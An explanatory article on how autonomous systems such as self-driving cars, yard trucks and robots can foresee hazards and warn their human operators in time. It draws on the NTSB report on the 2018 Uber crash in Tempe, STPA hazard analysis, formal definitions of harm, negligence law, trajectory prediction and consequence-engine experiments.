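# Autonomous systems that foresee hazards and warn their human operators before harm occurs

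## What it means to warn before harm, and why it matters

Cars, drones, warehouse robots and programs that edit files or send messages can now work for long stretches without a person controlling them, though someone usually supervises and can intervene. An early-warning system predicts problems in the machine's surroundings, in the machine itself or from its next actions, and alerts the supervisor while there is still time to prevent them. Designing one requires both predicting hazards and accounting for human attention, because even an excellent forecast is useless to someone who cannot act on it in time.

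### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes while an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The figures in the table come from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

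| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 mph | Using lidar (laser ranging), the software switches its classification repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then settles for a moment on "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
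| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and the software registers an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | An alarm sounds; the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator steers left |

The sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the car hit her. The alarm came in the last fifth of a second, when the car was less than four metres from her.

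Most of the delay, about 4.4 seconds, came from poor prediction. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. It also wasn't designed to predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

Uber deliberately built in the remaining second of delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. No alert sounded when this pause began, and nothing else in the car indicated that the operator had to act, although the design relied on her to do so.

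An earlier alarm might well have changed the outcome. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. Uber had arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning to be switched off whenever Uber's own software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, that warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, giving about twelve times as much warning as the operator got. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real margin could have been smaller.

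### The terms

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) define an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control. They add that such systems work in complex, changing or only partly observable surroundings and pursue goals that nobody has fully specified. In their description, the system repeatedly senses its surroundings, builds an understanding of them, decides what to do and acts. The operator is the person who supervises the system and can change or stop what it does. In Tempe, the operator sat in the driver's seat. Other operators sit in control rooms, or at a desk reading the changes that a coding program proposes.

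Harm is the loss itself, whether an injury, a wrecked vehicle or a deleted database. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that will lead to harm unless something changes. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a NASA paper, take a broader definition from insurance, on which a hazard is any situation that makes a loss more probable. A wet road is a hazard in the insurer's sense. In the narrower sense it becomes one only when a car is going too fast to stop on it, and the narrower sense is the useful one for warnings, because an alarm that sounded on every wet road would soon mean nothing. (Deciding which hazards to look for in the first place is the job of hazard analysis.)

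A system warns its operator when it reports a predicted hazard before harm occurs. The lead time is the time between the warning and the predicted harm. A warning about a real hazard is a hit, a real hazard without a warning is a miss, and a warning in a harmless situation is a false alarm. When hazards are rare, false alarms can outnumber hits even if the forecasts are quite accurate.

Under these definitions, a hit can be worthless if it comes too late. The alarm in Tempe preceded the collision, so a designer who counted hits without checking lead times would have to record it as a success. A warning can also be correct even though no harm follows, because a hazard is a state that leads to harm *unless something changes*, and the operator's reaction may be that change. Someone reading the log afterwards may therefore mistake a warning that saved a life for a false alarm.

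### What a machine can warn of

The most familiar warnings concern a danger outside the system, such as a pedestrian, another aircraft or a patient whose blood pressure is falling. The system has to perceive the danger and forecast how it will move or change. The operator then steers away, slows down or treats the patient.

A system can also warn of its own coming failure. Uber's car did this in one situation, when it was about to leave the mapped area in which its software could drive. An alert sounded early enough for the operator to take the wheel while the software was still in control. But when a sensor malfunctioned or the software developed a sudden fault, the alert sounded only as the software disengaged. To forecast its own failure, a machine must monitor its own workings, and the usual remedy is for a person to take over.

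A warning can also be about harm that the system's own planned action would cause. A robot arm may be about to swing through a space where someone is standing, or a coding program may be about to run a command that erases customer records. This can happen even when nothing outside the system has gone wrong and no component has broken. Because the system plans before it acts, it can check the plan first, and the remedy may be as simple as not going ahead. McDermid and colleagues make a similar distinction in their method for assessing safety, which examines errors in what a system senses and understands separately from decisions that would be undesirable even if its picture of the world were perfect.

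Real cases mix these kinds. The woman in Tempe was a hazard in the car's surroundings only because the car planned to keep going. The software's trouble classifying her was also a sign that its own perception was failing. It changed its classification several times within about three seconds, yet according to the NTSB it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. An alert tied to that instability might have reached the operator well before the software could identify the object or predict its path. It might also have gone off for every harmless object along the route that was hard to classify. The crash data cannot show which would have happened.

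### Why the warning has to come before the harm

Some harm is irreversible, so a machine that improves by learning from its accidents still needs some other protection against the first one. Months after the crash, Uber simulated the same scene with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Even if the company's own simulation is accurate, the newer software can help only future pedestrians.

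A second reason is that the operator usually cannot see what the machine will do next. The tablet in Uber's car showed the route and the car's movement along it. The NTSB describes no display showing how the software classified nearby objects or where it predicted they would go. Until very little time remains, the driver cannot tell whether the car will brake late or not at all.

Operators who supervise a machine that seldom requires intervention lose track of what is going on around it. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating alerts in automated cars, uses Endsley's definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. Endsley and her colleague Kiris tested the effect by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces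 a specialist's decisions. When the program failed, poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively taking in the program's output. How much control people kept also made a difference, and a follow-up study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate ways of dividing the work between person and computer to keep the person involved.

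The same pattern appears in newer kinds of supervision. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), from Cranfield University, describes how attention drifts during long, routine monitoring of autonomous vehicles, until a rare hazard suddenly demands intense effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds similar complaints among programmers who oversee coding agents (programs that write and change software by themselves) and grow "cognitively distant from the code they must review". That evidence is weaker than measured decision times because it rests partly on self-reports.

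A good warning gives the operator the third part of situation awareness, a projection of what is about to happen. An operator who looks up at an alarm still has to complete the other two parts, finding the object and working out what it is, before choosing what to do. The lead time has to cover all of these steps.

The operator in Tempe was an extreme case. She had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. The NTSB attributed this to automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully than they should, typically because it rarely fails. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. This is a problem for engineers, because making a machine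 more reliable tends to make its operator worse at catching the failures that remain.

Morris and colleagues instead suggest that long experience with a car in which she rarely had to intervene led the operator to shift the risk onto it, much as insured people take less care of what they have insured. They call their paper speculative, and we cannot tell from the record of a single drive which explanation is right. If theirs is right, reliable warnings could add to the problem by giving operators another reason to look away.

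### What a warning needs in order to help

A warning prevents harm only if the forecast is correct, it comes early enough for the operator to react, the operator responds, and the response removes the danger.

Suppose, with constructed figures, that a system correctly forecasts 90 percent of real hazards, that 80 percent of those forecasts arrive in time, that the operator responds to 70 percent of the timely warnings, and that 90 percent of the responses avert the harm. The share of hazards in which the warning prevents harm is then

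0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45.

No single figure looks alarming, yet the warnings fail to prevent harm in more than half of the cases. Multiplying the percentages is valid even if the four links are not independent, because each percentage applies only to the cases that got through the previous link. The result can never exceed the smallest factor, so if the operator responds 70 percent of the time, perfecting everything else raises the total only to 0.70. With the other figures unchanged, a perfect forecast would raise the total from 0.45 to only about 0.50, while an operator who responded 90 percent of the time would raise it to about 0.58.

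Designers can rarely improve one part of the warning process without affecting the others. Warning earlier means forecasting further ahead, with less certainty, and operators may learn to ignore a system that gives more false alarms.

In Tempe the software eventually forecast the collision, but it sounded the alarm too late for any human response to help. The operator had already looked up, about one second before impact, so the alarm probably contributed nothing. Some evidence suggests she would have responded to an earlier alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert signalled that the software was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. That was not an emergency, and people may react faster when they can see the danger or slower when they first have to work out what it is. Still, three seconds is longer than the 2.5 seconds Volvo's warning would have given her.

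An autonomous system can also prevent harm on its own. In the same Volvo simulations, automatic braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, with no help from the driver.

Many operators supervise their machines remotely. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of robot operators, describes people who oversee pavement delivery robots and similar machines, either by watching camera feeds continuously or by responding to alerts. In a hypothetical example of the same arrangement, a driverless truck moves trailers around a freight yard while one remote operator supervises it through its cameras. The truck travels at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h), brakes at 3 m/s² and can sense objects up to 60 m away. The operator can redirect or stop it at any moment, but on most shifts has no reason to.

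## Choosing which harms the system should watch for

No sensor can measure an injury that hasn't happened yet, so the designers of a warning system first have to turn the harms they want to prevent into events that the system can detect or predict. A hazard they leave out may never set off a warning.

### From losses to measurable conditions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a step-by-step method for choosing which harms a system should watch for. It is based on the idea that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components and the people around them control one another badly. The Tempe crash fits this description, since the one-second pause in braking relied on an operator who had received no alert.

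The analyst first lists the losses. In the constructed example of the yard truck, these are injury to anyone in the yard and damage to trailers, cargo or buildings. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends that hazard assessments also cover ethical harms, such as damage to people's psychological well-being. It also recommends that monitoring never become surveillance of workers. The truck's cameras film the yard staff all day, so loss of privacy arguably belongs on the list, although an alarm is unlikely to prevent it.

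Next come the hazards. A worker crossing the yard isn't one, but a truck moving towards a worker it can no longer stop for is. Braking at 3 m/s² from 8 m/s, the truck needs

8² / (2 × 3) ≈ 10.7 m

to stop, so the first hazard is that it moves towards a person or object less than 10.7 m ahead. A second is that it pulls a trailer away from the loading dock with someone still inside.

The analyst then maps who controls what. The operator can order the truck's software to stop or change course, the software commands the motor, steering and brakes, and the sensors report back. STPA calls a command that leads to a hazard an unsafe control action, and there are four ways for a command to become one:

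- Nobody gives it when the situation requires it.
- Someone gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends too soon or goes on too long.

The truck's software might brake too late, for instance, or release the brakes while a worker is still standing in front of the truck.

In the last step, the analyst looks for scenarios that explain how an unsafe command could come about, or why a safe one might not work. For the truck, three scenarios each lead to something the truck could measure.

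| What goes wrong | Scenario | What the truck could measure |
|---|---|---|
| The software brakes too late | A worker steps out from between two parked trailers | Whether the distance to anything in its path, or to the nearest place where a person could be hidden, will fall below its stopping distance |
| The software brakes in time, but the truck slows too little | Rain or spilled oil makes the ground slippery | Whether its actual deceleration falls short of 3 m/s² when it brakes |
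| The software pulls away while someone is loading the trailer | A dock worker marks the wrong trailer as ready | Whether the lock that holds the trailer to the dock is still closed |

A sensor range of 60 m doesn't guarantee a timely warning, because a worker may be hidden from the sensor. If someone could step out 8 m ahead, the truck can't stop in time unless it has already slowed to about 6.9 m/s (the square root of 2 × 3 × 8), even if the brakes respond at once. If a slippery surface limits braking to 2 m/s², the stopping distance at full speed grows from 10.7 m to 16 m, and a warning based on the shorter distance will come too late.

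Some scenarios need a check outside the truck. If the video link fails, the truck can't send a warning over it, so the operator's console has to detect that the video has stopped.

Research teams have turned hazards into checks in much the same way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which a program continuously checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker. In another case, a robot hands table legs to a person only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right. A third team wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that captures space debris. Its monitoring software caught faults the team had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The truck's 3 m/s² is also an assumption that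 the hardware may not meet, so it is worth measuring in the yard.

### When a bad outcome is a harm done by the machine

A machine can correctly forecast that someone will end up hurt or ill even though its planned action would not be the cause. This matters for warnings because an operator who cancels the wrong action can make things worse.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a formal definition. They give every possible outcome a score for the affected person's welfare, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They also set a default score *d*, which is roughly what the person was entitled to expect. An action with outcome *o* harms the person if two conditions hold:

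1. The outcome is worse than the default: u(*o*) < *d*.
2. There was an alternative action, and taking the actual action instead of it caused *o* instead of some better outcome *o′*: u(*o*) < u(*o′*).

Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened doesn't always show whether an action caused harm. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so by that comparison the drone did no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by holding some of the actual facts fixed. The rebels did not in fact kill the refugees, and if that is held fixed, the refugees would have lived had the drone not attacked.

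One of their examples, taken from the philosophical literature, shows how a bad outcome can fail to be a harm. Barney has a painful disease. Pills A and B together would cure him, pill A alone cures him partially, and without pill A nothing helps. He takes only pill A and is partially cured. If the default is full health, the outcome falls short of it, so the first condition holds. The second fails, because the alternative, not taking pill A, would have left him with no cure at all. Taking pill A therefore did not harm him, and the same would be true if a machine had dispensed it. Withholding pill B is a separate action, and it did harm him under the same definition, because adding pill B would have cured him. If a machine forecast "patient not cured" and attached the warning to pill A, it would be warning the operator about the only action that helped Barney.

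In another of their examples, an autonomous car detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert him and steers into a safety fence, which injures him. He would have been injured far more severely if the car had done nothing. By the definition, the car harmed Bob, because he could expect to arrive uninjured and hitting the fence caused his injury. But the manufacturer can answer that the only alternative was worse. Beckers and colleagues reserve the term *strict harm* for cases where the alternative would not actually have been worse.

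Bob replies that the car had a third option, to alert him. He says he would have swerved around the stationary car, and if he is right, his car did him strict harm. The formal analysis can't settle this, but it shows that the two sides disagree about whether "alert the driver" was an available action and what would have followed from it. The answers depend partly on timing. The operator in Tempe once took control three seconds after an alert. A driver that quick would have had five seconds left, but one who needs ten seconds to take control would have had no time left.

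Philosophers disagree about such cases. Beckers and colleagues report that Carlson, Johansson and Risberg find no harm in an example built like Bob's, and that Bradley would drop the concept of harm altogether. Richens, Beard and Thompson have a rival formal definition that compares what was done with a default *action*. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm even if the patient then has a rare and severe allergic reaction, because following the guidelines is the default action.

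Their own default also has a drawback, since they give no general method for choosing it. In one of their examples, a hospital's image-reading system is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses an operable brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would probably have found, and the hospital compares it with what its best available policy could deliver, so each side's default supports the verdict it wants.

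The choice of default determines how far the yard truck's list of hazards should extend beyond its own movements. If its cameras pick up smoke from a shed, not reporting it counts as a harm when the yard has come to rely on the truck for fire warnings, but only as a failure to help when nobody expects a truck to give them.

### What the law expects a maker to foresee

Courts will also judge the list of hazards, usually after an accident. In the United States, someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the breach and the injury were closely enough connected, which lawyers call proximate cause. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that foreseeability can matter to three of these requirements.

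In a negligence case, the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. Most states consider foreseeability at this stage, some in great detail, but Arizona and Wisconsin no longer do. The jury then decides on breach by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, how likely and severe the harm was, and what precautions were possible. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Two people who drive home equally drunk are equally negligent, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. On proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk, and a claim can fail if the chain of events was too strange.

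Autonomous agents are hard to fit into this scheme because their makers can't always predict or explain the agents' behavior. Abungu imagines a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that nobody could have anticipated this particular failure, which arose from how the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data. In a state where the judge examines foreseeability closely at the duty stage, that argument could end the case before a jury hears it.

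Legal scholars disagree about how much should change. Abungu cites Bathaee's question of how a reasonable person could foresee what a system's own builders cannot. Herbosch and Weil answer that only the general type of harm needs to be foreseeable. Abungu agrees and adds that developers caused the systems' opacity themselves by choosing designs that perform well but are harder to understand. On this view, courts should accept at the duty stage that an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) can foreseeably injure people. Developers could still argue to the jury that they had taken reasonable care.

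Esper and Keating, writing about negligence in general, object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that it is unfair to hold people responsible for injuries they couldn't foresee, and pointless because nobody can take precautions against the unforeseeable. Abungu replies that the jury would still consider foreseeability later, that compensating victims is also a purpose of the law, and that the rule might push developers towards more transparent designs. The last point is plausible for hazards that a careful analysis would have found, but weaker for those nobody could have listed, because developers wouldn't know what to guard against.

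Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, want to calculate the answer. They adapt a formula that US courts use in negligence cases, under which a harm counts as reasonably foreseeable if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss.

In the first example, a child runs after a ball into a quiet street. With illustrative figures, the burden of stopping is 28,000 and the expected loss is 1,162,965. The accident is foreseeable because the burden is smaller than the expected loss. On a busy highway, stopping suddenly could kill the car's own passengers when the next vehicle runs into it. The burden is then 1,878,000 and the expected loss is 868,190, which makes the accident "unforeseeable".

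That label is odd, because in the highway example the car has foreseen the accident: two seconds before the collision, it puts the chance of a fatal injury at 45 percent. The calculation shows that the burden of an emergency stop would outweigh its benefit, and Abungu treats the likelihood, the severity and the available precautions as parts of the question of breach. A warning system has to separate whether a harm is foreseeable from whether a precaution against it is justified. A hazard may be well worth a warning even when the machine has no good option left, and an earlier warning might have made a less burdensome precaution possible.

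Kraus and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous vehicle may be more to blame for some accidents than a human driver would be, because it can predict more. A recorded forecast is evidence of what the machine predicted. US courts consider what a defendant knew or should have known at the time, but it is an open question whether a company "knows" what its software has calculated.

Suppose the yard truck's log shows that its software estimated a 30 percent risk of collision four seconds before impact but sent no warning. The maker could hardly claim that such a collision was unforeseeable. If the log shows that a warning did reach the operator, the question becomes how the operator responded. And if a hundred trucks have recorded high risks at the same blind corner for months, a court might well decide that someone should have reviewed the logs.

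A record can also help the defence if it shows that the forecast risk was low and that such forecasts were usually right. Hindsight can mislead people after an accident, because one correct forecast stands out from thousands of similar ones that were not followed by harm.

All this could tempt a company to forecast less or to delete its logs. Abungu's argument about design choices may answer this, because not keeping records is also a choice. US courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct made it hard for the injured person to produce evidence. The hazard analysis also records what the maker foresaw, but a maker that left out an obvious hazard would have a poor defence, because it should have known about it.

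### Hazards that nobody listed

An analyst can't prove that the list an STPA produces is complete, and the worst accident may come from something that isn't on it. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that such gaps are unavoidable. People will invent new objects after the machine is in service, and customers will use it in places its developers never considered. Developers skip some unlikely events to save time and money. Even ordinary events combine in more ways than anyone can test, and attackers look for whatever the developers missed.

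Designers can still add harms to the list before the machine goes into service. Marron and colleagues suggest imagining the machine in a harsher setting than the intended one, such as a self-driving car in a medieval alley full of tourists, and then applying the lessons to the intended setting. They also recommend looking for places where a simulation is too uniform. If all the simulated pedestrians behave alike, designers should ask how the car would respond to a street juggler or a drunken brawl.

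For the remaining hazards, engineers can add a general check for anything abnormal, with a cautious response that doesn't depend on identifying the cause. Marron and colleagues propose rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", which for a vehicle in a plant yard may mean stopping at once. If a large unknown object blocks its route, the vehicle could look the object up online, nudge it gently to find out whether it is an empty box, or call for help. But harmless things can be unfamiliar too, so the operator may get many unnecessary calls. The check also misses any danger that looks normal to the sensors, such as a trailer that looks empty from the truck but has a loader inside.

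Another reply is to collect reports of near misses and add the hazards they reveal to every machine's list. Pilots and air traffic controllers have long reported near misses confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Marron and colleagues propose that vehicles share what they learn about unfamiliar objects, such as strange farm machinery, so that other vehicles are better prepared to meet them. This can't help with an accident that happens without a near miss before it. Also, if the truck records an event only when one of its three conditions is met, its reports will cover only hazards that are already on the list. It should also record all hard braking and every time the operator steps in, whatever the reason.

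Designers can also reduce the number of hazards a system must watch for by limiting where and when it may operate. The *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* recommend defining a robot's tasks and missions in advance, including the hazards to expect where it will work. They also recommend monitoring it in use, because the real surroundings may differ from what the designers assumed. A fenced yard with a low speed limit rules out many surprises, but visitors and new equipment still enter, and the monitoring covers only the assumptions that someone wrote down. The crash in Tempe, for example, happened inside the area that Uber had mapped for its car.

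Some hazards could get past all of these measures. Suppose a contractor parks a flatbed lorry in the yard with steel pipes sticking out behind it, too high for the truck's range sensors to detect. The sensors show a clear path, so nothing looks abnormal. No truck has ever had a near miss with overhanging pipes, and the lorry is allowed in the yard. The operator might see the pipes on camera if she happened to be looking.

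## Predicting physical harm from planned movements

Listing a hazard only helps if the system can predict it. For the hypothetical yard truck, the system must predict whether a person will come within the truck's 10.7 m stopping distance while it is still driving towards them. The software has the truck's planned path but can only estimate the person's. The method that needs the least computing power assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are now. With more computing power, the software can work out every place the person could reach, or simulate each action open to the truck and compare the results.

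### Extending the current paths

Let **r** be the person's position relative to the truck, and **v** the person's velocity relative to the truck. If neither changes speed or direction, the distance between them after *t* seconds is |**r** + *t* **v**|. It is smallest at the time of closest approach,

*T* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²,

where the dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. The distance of closest approach is then

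*D* = |**r** + *T* **v**|.

Suppose the truck is driving at 8 m/s, and a person 40 m ahead and 6 m to the side is walking towards its path at 1.2 m/s. Measured along and across the path, **r** = (40, 6) and **v** = (−8, −1.2), so

*T* = (40 × 8 + 6 × 1.2) / (8² + 1.2²) = 327.2 / 65.44 = 5.0 s.

By then the gap has closed in both directions, since 40 − 8 × 5 = 0 and 6 − 1.2 × 5 = 0. So *D* is zero, and the truck hits the person. A negative *T* would have meant the two were already moving apart.

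However, the person's exact walking speed is uncertain. Suppose it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and the truck hits anyone within 1.5 m of the centre of its path. After 5 s, the person's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 m. The truck hits the person if they are within one standard deviation of their forecast position, which has a probability of about 68 percent. Doubling the prediction horizon (how far ahead the system forecasts) to 10 s doubles the standard deviation to 3 m. The probability then falls to about 38 percent, because 1.5 m is only half a standard deviation.

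The truck can't predict 10 s ahead, because the person would be 80 m away and the truck's sensors reach only 60 m. At 60 m, which is 7.5 s ahead, the probability for someone on a collision course is about 50 percent.

A longer horizon also makes harmless situations look more dangerous. If the forecast puts a second person 4.5 m from the centre of the path when the truck passes, the probability of hitting them is about 2 percent with a spread of 1.5 m and about 14 percent with a spread of 3 m. The person on a collision course therefore has 30 times the second person's risk with a 5 s horizon but less than three times with a 10 s horizon, and changing the warning threshold cannot restore the difference.

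The bell curve is a doubtful assumption. A pedestrian who notices the truck will probably either stop at the edge of its path or hurry across, but a curve centred on 1.2 m/s gives the most weight to someone who keeps walking at about that speed. The calculation also requires a reliable velocity, so the system must track the person for at least a moment, which Uber's software repeatedly failed to do in Tempe.

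Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, measured how well extrapolation works in traffic. They replayed recordings from two congested Californian freeways and replaced one recorded car with a simulated automated one. For each manoeuvre the car could make, such as changing lanes or slowing down, they forecast the next two seconds. They labelled an outcome dangerous if the time to collision (how long two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds) fell below 1.5 s.

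Extrapolation at constant velocity identified 92.3 percent of the dangerous manoeuvres and gave false alarms for 17.0 percent of the safe ones. A trained world model, which predicts the next state of the surroundings from the present state and a proposed action, identified 92.7 percent and gave false alarms for 10.0 percent. The gap in detection was wider on a simulated roundabout, where cars follow curves. Extrapolation identified 71 percent of the dangerous manoeuvres there, compared with 92.5 percent for the world model.

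Many of extrapolation's false alarms occurred because it assumes that the driver behind won't brake, so slowing down appears likely to cause a rear-end collision. A warning system with this fault would warn the operator against braking. When a passenger asked the car to stop in the freeway traffic, extrapolation forecast a rear-end collision in 69 percent of the decisions, against 37 percent for the world model. With extrapolation, the car took 3.4 s to stop instead of 1.8 s.

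Even so, simple extrapolation prevented nearly all the collisions. Without any forecast, the software driving the car crashed in 48.2 percent of 500 episodes. It crashed in 1.8 percent with extrapolation and 2.8 percent with the world model, a difference small enough to be chance. Qu and colleagues gave the software the exact position of every vehicle, which no real car has. Each of the other cars followed its recorded path until the automated car got in its way, and then a standard formula for following traffic controlled it. The world model's advantage in predicting reactions therefore comes partly from predicting that formula, and real drivers may be harder to predict.

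### Computing everything that could happen

Reachability analysis uses everyone's current position and limits on how they can move to compute the reachable set, which contains every state they could be in at a given time. It does not require guessing what a person will do. If no state in the set is a collision, a collision at that time is impossible as long as the limits hold. Extrapolating one path or simulating many cannot give that guarantee, because either could miss the dangerous path.

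Suppose nobody in the constructed yard can move faster than 2 m/s. The truck reaches a point 40 m ahead in 5 s, and in that time a person can cover 10 m. Anyone at that point who is standing within 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 m of the centre of the truck's path could be in its way when it arrives. The check treats a worker leaning on a fence 11 m away the same as one walking towards the path. In a yard where people work along the loading docks, it would raise an alarm on almost every trip.

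If the software assumes that people move no faster than 2 m/s, the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who runs. Raising the limit to 5 m/s covers runners, but the strip that has to be empty then extends 26.5 m to either side. A cyclist may exceed whatever limit the designer picks, and would then not be covered. The guarantee also doesn't cover a person the sensors haven't detected, unless the software assumes that someone is standing in every place hidden from the sensors.

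For a walking person, the reachable set is a circle. For a trailer swinging behind a truck, or an arm with several joints, software usually can't compute the exact set, so it uses a larger one that is certain to contain it. This preserves the guarantee but causes even more false alarms. The method suits hazards that have no intentions to predict, such as ocean currents of uncertain strength. Farrell and colleagues describe a case study in which the developers of an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables used reachability calculations during operation to allow for uncertainty about its surroundings.

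Designers can cut the number of alarms by checking only whether the truck could still stop in time if it braked now. Braking at 3 m/s² from 8 m/s, the truck stops in about 2.7 s and travels 10.7 m. A person walking at 2 m/s covers 5.3 m in that time. The truck can't hit someone walking at that speed who starts more than 16 m ahead of it or more than 6.8 m to the side.

This works for automatic brakes, but much less well for warnings. If an operator needs three seconds to respond, as the one in Tempe did after an earlier alert, the truck travels another 24 m and the person another 6 m before the brakes come on. The zone that must be free of people then extends 46 m ahead and 12.8 m to either side, making its area about five times as large. Most of the unnecessary warnings would come from allowing for this delay.

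### Simulating each action before choosing

A machine with a simulator of itself and its surroundings can test an action before performing it. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) calls such a simulator a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's normal controller, simulates each possible action, scores the results for danger and passes the scores to the part of the controller that selects the robot's next action.

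The scores range from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The paper explains them with an example in which a robot and a person are both near a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe; the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed, and the person stays out of the hole |
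| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe; the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person, which here is bumping into them. Winfield and colleagues used the scores to choose actions, but a system could also use the same table to warn an operator. If the robot plans to stand still, the 10 in the third column is a predicted hazard, and the row below "straight ahead" contains a remedy to suggest to the operator.

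The experiments used small wheeled robots in a 2.2 by 1.8 m arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot H stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole. Robot A had a consequence engine, which simulated about 30 possible actions every half second, each 10 s into the future. It could do this because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, on a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi.

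Robot A avoided the hole every time when it was alone in the arena. When robot H headed for the hole, A left its route to cut in front of H, and H turned away in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a second robot standing in for a human, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A rescued at least one of the two about 58 percent of the time and both 9 percent of the time.

In those failures, the engine correctly predicted that both robots would reach the hole, but it started afresh every half second and nothing in it favoured one robot over the other. In the run that Winfield and colleagues show in detail, A tried to rescue both until it was too late for either. It succeeded in other runs because slight differences in starting position or timing meant it detected one danger first. An alarm driven by the same engine might switch back and forth between two hazards while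 the operator was deciding which to deal with.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, reduced such switching in a later version for humanoid robots. Their software imposed the best action only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, though they tested it with a single "human" and so never repeated the dilemma. The robot also had a simple model of human behaviour, which assumed that the "human" would walk in a straight line to whichever of two places it was facing and would stop if the robot came within half a metre. These assumptions held in the tests because the "human" was another robot programmed to behave that way. A real person might step around the robot and carry on towards the danger.

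The best measurements of safety come from a corridor test in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018). A robot had to get from one end of a small arena to the other while five others wandered around. The researchers counted as unsafe any moment when another robot was within 22 cm. They ran the test 54 times with a consequence engine and 54 times with only short-range sensors for avoiding obstacles.

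| | Short-range sensors only | With consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time unsafe | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |

The engine removed most of the danger, but the crossing took 60 percent longer. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because a motion-capture system gave the robot the position of every other robot, and the robot's simulator ran exactly the same control program as the other robots. The researchers suggest that the wandering robots could at best represent people absorbed in their smartphones.

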